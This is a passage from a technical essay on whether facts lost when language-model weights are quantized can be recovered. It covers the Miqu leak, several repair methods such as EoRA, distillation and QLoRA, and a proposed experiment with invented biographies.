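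The two problems would overlap if a developer merged different adapters into copies of one model and rounded each copy separately. The files would then be roundings of almost the same weights. The method of Horwitz and colleagues treats each file as the original plus an adapter, so it would need to be changed to allow for rounding error. Apple keeps its adapters separate from the main weights, so someone who copied everything could leave the adapters out.

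### The Miqu leak

In January 2024, a closed model leaked in rounded form only. On about January 28, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it as miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and a link appeared on the forum 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported speculation that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", after the French company Mistral. In a post dated January 31, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduces, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2.

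The file list of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* shows three versions and no 16-bit file. The model has about 69 billion weights, which gives these averages:

| File | Size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| "5-bit" | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |
| "4-bit" | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| "2-bit" | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |

At 16 bits the model would take up 138 GB.

Other users soon converted the 5-bit file to 16 bits. VentureBeat quotes a machine-learning scientist who called one of these conversions a "good unquantized version", which is true only of the file format. The user who made it, 152334H, described it more carefully on Hugging Face as "dequantised from q5 to f16". 152334H reported that the outputs of the converted model and the 5-bit original matched roughly but not entirely. Given the same request, the two models began with the same 22 words and then wrote different texts. Different software does the arithmetic slightly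 differently, which is probably enough to change one word where two candidates have nearly equal scores, and the texts diverge from there.

The conversion scored 74.0% on MMLU in 152334H's own test and 75.5% on a public leaderboard. These scores show that the leaked model was capable, but outsiders had no 16-bit original to compare the conversion with, so they couldn't tell whether it had restored anything. In *Generational loss*, a Hugging Face discussion of re-rounded versions, the person who made them informally estimated that converting the 5-bit file upwards, even to 16 bits, could improve perplexity by at most 0.1%, which would be hard to detect. On the page for *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, the perplexity of a single re-rounded 2-bit file ranges from 4.22 to 3.64, depending on how much text the model could see at once.

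In *Remove extra degrees of freedom*, the user jukofyork proposed combining all three leaked files to narrow down the original weights. The files total 115.7 GB, less than the original's 138 GB, so they couldn't determine every digit even if they repeated no information. They do repeat some, because all three record roughly how large each weight is.

The plan also depends on how the leaker made the smaller files. In the Hugging Face discussion *An interesting yet useless consideration over the fp16 being out or not*, a user noticed that the 2-bit file's size matched a format that the llama.cpp software had just adopted that January. Someone must therefore have made the file shortly before the leak, either from the 5-bit file or from a more precise copy. Another participant doubted that the leaker had ever had a more precise copy. If the 2-bit file came from the 5-bit one, combining them would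 gain nothing. No result of jukofyork's proposal seems to have been published.

When Mistral's Mensch commented on the leaked files in the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, several users asked him to release the 16-bit weights, and one argued that those would be better than any conversion. These requests would have been unnecessary if conversion had recovered the original weights.

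Developers can also protect a model by relying on the fact that rounding can't be reversed. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (2023) describes a watermark planted in the full-precision weights. According to the paper, nobody can recover an unwatermarked full-precision model from the quantized version. Mistral may have used a different kind of watermark.

The Decoder reported that in early community tests the leaked model, Miqu, still matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most cases. Others used the converted file for further training, so conversion was useful even though it added no knowledge. Most of the model's ability had survived in the 5-bit file, which fits Migdał's finding that versions of Qwen3.6 with 5 or more bits scored the same as the original on obscure questions. Miqu had probably lost little, so it is a weak test of recovery. A 2-bit phone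 model would have lost more and would have fewer bits from which to recover it.

### Phone models trained with rounded weights

Mistral's leaked file was a rounded copy of a finished model, but Apple's 2025 phone model went through quantization-aware training (QAT), which makes "the original weights" ambiguous. QAT adjusts a set of unrounded weights that affect the model's answers only after rounding, so training cannot directly store facts in the digits that rounding removes. An attacker who recovered the unrounded weights would probably learn few facts that the 2-bit copy lacks.

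The model worth recovering is the earlier 16-bit one, which scored slightly higher on MMLU. An attacker would have to undo the extra quantization-aware training as well as the rounding. Unlike a small adapter, this training can change every weight. Horwitz and colleagues consider full fine-tuning probably the hardest kind to reverse, even when the weights have not been rounded.

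## How much lost recall returns with outside help

Bringing back the original model's behaviour takes information from outside the copied file, and there are four likely sources:

| Source | What it can supply | Would someone with only extracted weights have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The original full-precision model | The exact rounding errors, and answers to imitate | No |
| A published related model | Similar answers to imitate | Sometimes (Gemma 4 for Gemini Nano 4, but no obvious candidate for Apple's models) |
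| General text | Practice at predicting text and answering questions | Yes |
| Text that contains the missing facts | The facts themselves | Only if they can find it |

Nearly all the studies that restored the most accuracy used the original model, because the researchers had it and were trying to build better compressed models. Someone with only a phone's files therefore couldn't expect results as good. A phone maker's recovery adapters don't change this, since they usually come with the compressed model.

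### Corrections computed from the original weights

Given both the original and the quantized model, one can subtract the rounded weights from the original ones and store part of the difference in an adapter. *EoRA* (Liu, Khadkevich and colleagues, 2024) does this without any training. The adapter is too small to hold the whole difference, so the method runs sample text through the model and keeps the errors that change its activations most.

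In one experiment, the 8 billion weights of a Llama 3 model were rounded using GPTQ, and the model was then given adapters of rank 128, eight times the rank of Apple's. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Original | 4 bits | 4 bits, corrected | 3 bits | 3 bits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 50.4 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 31.7 |
| MathQA | 40.1 | 34.1 | 37.2 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
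| GSM8K | 36.2 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 0.5 | 11.9 |

The corrections recovered about half of the 4-bit loss on MathQA and roughly a third on the other two tests. These figures may overstate the method's benefit, because the sample text included practice questions for the same tests. The 3-bit scores are unusually low, probably because each scale covered a whole channel of weights instead of a small group. None of the three tests measures recall of rare facts.

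Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Align, Then Correct*, used a similar approach on Qwen3 models at 2 bits, with a more elaborate rounding method and adapters of rank 64. They measured perplexity on web text not used for the correction, and average accuracy on seven common-sense tests. The last column is the share of the loss that the correction recovered.

| Model and measure | Original | 2 bits | Corrected | Recovered |
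|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, perplexity | 15.24 | 19.19 | 17.17 | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B, accuracy | 69.4 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 26% |
| Qwen3 4B, perplexity | 19.84 | 29.21 | 21.36 | 84% |
| Qwen3 4B, accuracy | 66.7 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 28% |

Perplexity recovered two to three times as much as accuracy did, so a repair that looks nearly complete when measured by perplexity can leave most of the wrong answers uncorrected. At 3 and 4 bits, the corrected 8B model had lower perplexity than the original, but its accuracy was no better than the original's to within a tenth of a point. Such a correction is partly adapting the model to text, which is different from restoring it.

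The adaptation comes from the second of the method's two steps, which needs only text and the rounded model. When Song and colleagues applied that step alone to the 2-bit 8B model, accuracy went from 62.8% to 62.7% and perplexity got worse. This result gives no sign that text alone is enough, but it isn't a fair test, because they designed the step to follow the first, which uses the original weights.

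### Training the rounded model to imitate the original

Distillation trains the rounded model to match the original's probabilities, token by token. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* applied it to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The researchers rounded a little under half of the weights to 2 bits and kept the rest at 16. They then trained adapters on the rounded layers to match the original model's probabilities on 10,000 passages it had generated.

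| Test | Original | Partly 2-bit | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 59.3 | 3.4 | 53.4 |
| GSM8K, short version | 56.3 | 1.5 | 27.8 |

The model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing, then regained about four-fifths of the loss. The ten thousand general passages used in the recovery are unlikely to have contained the answers to an exam this broad, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the rounding in a form the model couldn't use. A collapsed score is therefore weak evidence that the facts are gone. This result may not apply to phones, however, because half of this model's weights were intact, and a phone's copy may have been rounded throughout.

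In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rounded nearly everything to about 2 bits in models including Phi-4-mini, a phone-sized model with 3.8 billion weights. With ordinary rounding, Phi-4-mini scored about 29% on a set of seven question-answering tests, which is roughly chance, compared with 71.0% for the original. Replacing each block of weights with an entry from a shared codebook gave scores of 56% to 63%, depending on the calibration text. Training the compressed model to imitate the original then added 0.5 to 2.5 points, and the best repaired version scored 64.1%.

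Written answers improved more. One version's average score on a maths test and a programming test rose from 37.4% to 49.6%, still below the original's 73.2%. Its score for following instructions fell from 32.2% to 27.7%.

Sukthanker and colleagues also tried a 4-bit copy of the original as the model to imitate, and it worked as well as the 16-bit original (63.6% against 63.5%). The model to imitate therefore doesn't have to be at full precision, which makes it more plausible that a published relative could help. But a 4-bit copy of the same model is a much closer match than Gemma 4 is to Gemini Nano 4, and none of these repair studies tested a model that was only related. Anyone who had the 4-bit copy would also have little reason to repair the 2-bit one.

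### Training on text without the original

In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) show how much the original model contributes to recovery. They rounded several Nvidia models to a 4-bit format and trained each once on text alone and once to imitate the original on text. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

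| Model and test | Original | 4 bits | Text alone | Imitating the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, GPQA | 66.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B, GPQA | 64.0 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| AceReason 7B, AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

Training on text alone left two of the three models worse than they were before repair. Ordinary measures can miss this. For example, after training on text alone, the 49-billion-weight model predicted unseen text exactly as well as the original did. But its predictions were much further from the original's than those of the version that imitated the original, with a KL divergence of 0.311 compared with 0.004.

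QLoRA, a widely used method, freezes the 4-bit weights and trains an adapter that starts at zero, so it doesn't need the original full-precision weights. *LoftQ* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead starts the adapter from the rounding error, which requires the original weights. Liu and colleagues trained 4-bit Llama 3 models with each method on practice questions for the tests, and gave a full-precision model the same training with an ordinary adapter.

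| Model | ARC-Challenge, before | After | MathQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.4 | 56.4 | 40.1 | 53.6 |
| 4 bits, QLoRA | 45.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 51.4 |
| 4 bits, LoftQ | 45.9 | 54.5 | 34.1 | 54.0 |

After QLoRA training, the quantized model scored higher on both tests than the full-precision model had before this training. The same training raised the full-precision model's ARC-Challenge score by 6.0 points and the quantized model's by 8.2, so only about 2.2 points of the quantized model's gain made up for quantization. That is about half of the 4.5 points it had lost.

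*An empirical study of LLaMA3 quantization* (2024) trained adapters for a rounded 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on Alpaca, a small set of general instructions and answers. Rounding had already lowered the model's MMLU score, and the training lowered it further.

Results at 2 bits conflict. Li and colleagues reported that LoftQ was especially effective at that precision, but *LowRA* (2025) got different results. *LowRA* attributes the difference to settings that the LoftQ team had not released, different hardware and the way the LoftQ experiments simulated rounding. In *Balancing Fidelity and Plasticity* (2025), a 2-bit Llama 3.1 model trained with LoftQ on 52,000 examples still scored 24–25% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. In an older study, *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models* (2023), a 2-bit LLaMA with 65 billion weights scored higher on MMLU after further training than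 a 16-bit LLaMA with 13 billion weights and no further training. That comparison doesn't show how much of the larger model's own knowledge came back.

### Recovering a fact and learning it again

To show that training has recovered facts a quantized model lost, the model must recall lost facts that were absent from the training data. If the model no longer gives a minor official's birthday and is then trained on a page that states the date, a correct answer may only mean that it learned the date from the page, as a model that had never known it could have done.

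*Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) distinguishes forgotten knowledge, which has to be supplied from outside the model, from displaced knowledge, which is still in the weights but no longer accessible to the model. The paper links adapters with forgotten knowledge and better prompts with displaced knowledge. But an adapter can also restore access to displaced knowledge, as the MMLU recovery at 2 bits suggests, so recovery with an adapter doesn't show which kind of loss occurred.

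*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model trained on one set of facts and then only on new ones. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, then returned as training on the new facts continued. The old facts never reappeared in the training data, so they must have survived in the weights. However, this loss came from further training, and loss caused by rounding errors from quantization may behave differently.

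A fact can also be partly lost. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that signs of hidden knowledge before training were the best predictor of which medical terms a model would learn to match with their codes. A quantized model might therefore relearn a partly lost fact from fewer examples than a new model would need. This can't be assumed, though, because the collapsed ternary biography models learned more slowly than a model trained from scratch.

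The closest result to recovery in a quantized model involves a skill rather than facts. Xin and colleagues trained the quantized AceReason model to imitate the original on programming text alone. Its score on AIME, a maths competition, rose from 58.7% to 62.0%, the same score it reached when the training text also included maths. Facts may not recover this way, because programming and maths share a style of reasoning, while one person's birthday has nothing in common with another's. The original model's probabilities also guided the training.

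### A test on harmless facts

Researchers could test recovery with invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. They would train a model on the biographies, round its weights, continue training it on the biographies of half the people, and then ask it about the other half. This would measure whether the model's own answers improve, unlike training a separate program to look for facts in the model's signals.

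A rise in correct answers would not be enough by itself, because further training changes recall even in models that nobody has rounded:

- *Practice with the questions can help.* *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a little training on a form of request improved retrieval of facts that the model had never seen in that form.
- *New facts can displace old ones.* In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), training on new people made recall of earlier ones collapse within a few hundred steps, and mixing in some of the earlier people partly restored it.
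- *The choice of facts matters.* *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that training on the better-known half of a set of facts gave scores 6% higher on PopQA than training on the lesser-known half.

The control group is therefore the full-precision model, with exactly the same extra training. Here is how the result might look for 1,000 questions about people whom the repair data leaves out, with invented numbers:

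| Model | Correct before extra training | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Rounded | 400 | 480 | +80 |

The model lost 200 correct answers after rounding and regained 80 with outside help. But 20 of those 80 probably came from practice with the questions, since the control also gained 20. The best estimate of recovery is therefore 60 answers, or 30% of the loss. The researchers would have to choose the questions before rounding, because if they retested only those the rounded model got wrong, some answers would improve by luck and look like recovered facts.

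Testing the claim about rare facts would require original training text that mentions some people far less often than others. Another group of models, trained without any text about the held-out people, would show how many answers come from guessing.

An adapter's size also limits how many lost facts it can store itself. Even if a rank-16 adapter stored 2 bits of fact per weight, it could replace only about 2.5% of the capacity that 4-bit GPTQ destroyed in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. If such an adapter brought back 30% of the lost facts, nearly all of the recovered facts must have survived in the rounded weights.

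A version with real facts could use the design of *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). That study sorts facts into those the model knows well and those it doesn't know, trains on some of each, and holds out other facts it knows well to measure forgetting. Rounding the model's weights after the sorting would make this a test of recovery, if the sets included obscure facts the model could answer before rounding.

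Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a repaired quantized model has recovered its lost facts or learned them from the repair data. In 2023, *Compressing LLMs* listed recovering lost knowledge with adapters as future work. Repair studies since then have mostly used general benchmarks, which can't show whether a fact was recovered or supplied by the repair data.

### A lasting barrier, or a search for the missing text

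The loss may be a lasting barrier for someone who has only the extracted weights. The most successful repairs used the original model, which that person lacks, and general text has been a poor substitute. Even when trained to imitate the original, the 2-bit version of Phi-4-mini stayed about 7 points below it. If a fact is completely gone from the weights, the data-processing inequality rules out computing it from the file alone.

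If a model loses a fact through rounding, the remaining task is to find text that contains it. Much of what a model learns comes from pages that people can read too. *Compressing LLMs* found that compressed models do quite well when the relevant text is in the prompt, so someone who finds the right page can put it in the prompt or read it themselves, without repairing the model.

When quantization removes a publicly available fact from a model, the loss seems to slow users down without blocking them for good, because they can look the fact up. The barrier would be lasting only for facts whose source is private or has disappeared, and a phone-sized model probably learned few of those. Looking a fact up is harder for someone who doesn't know where to look, or that there is anything to look for. The original model could help that person by recalling an obscure detail that the quantized model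 has lost. How much the loss slows them down depends on whether a search engine or a larger open model would lead them to the same detail.

Both conclusions also assume that the facts are gone. If the test on biographies showed that held-out facts return after training on unrelated people, someone could regain part of the loss without finding the missing text. If almost none returned, they would have to find the text, and the difficulty of finding it would determine how large the barrier is.
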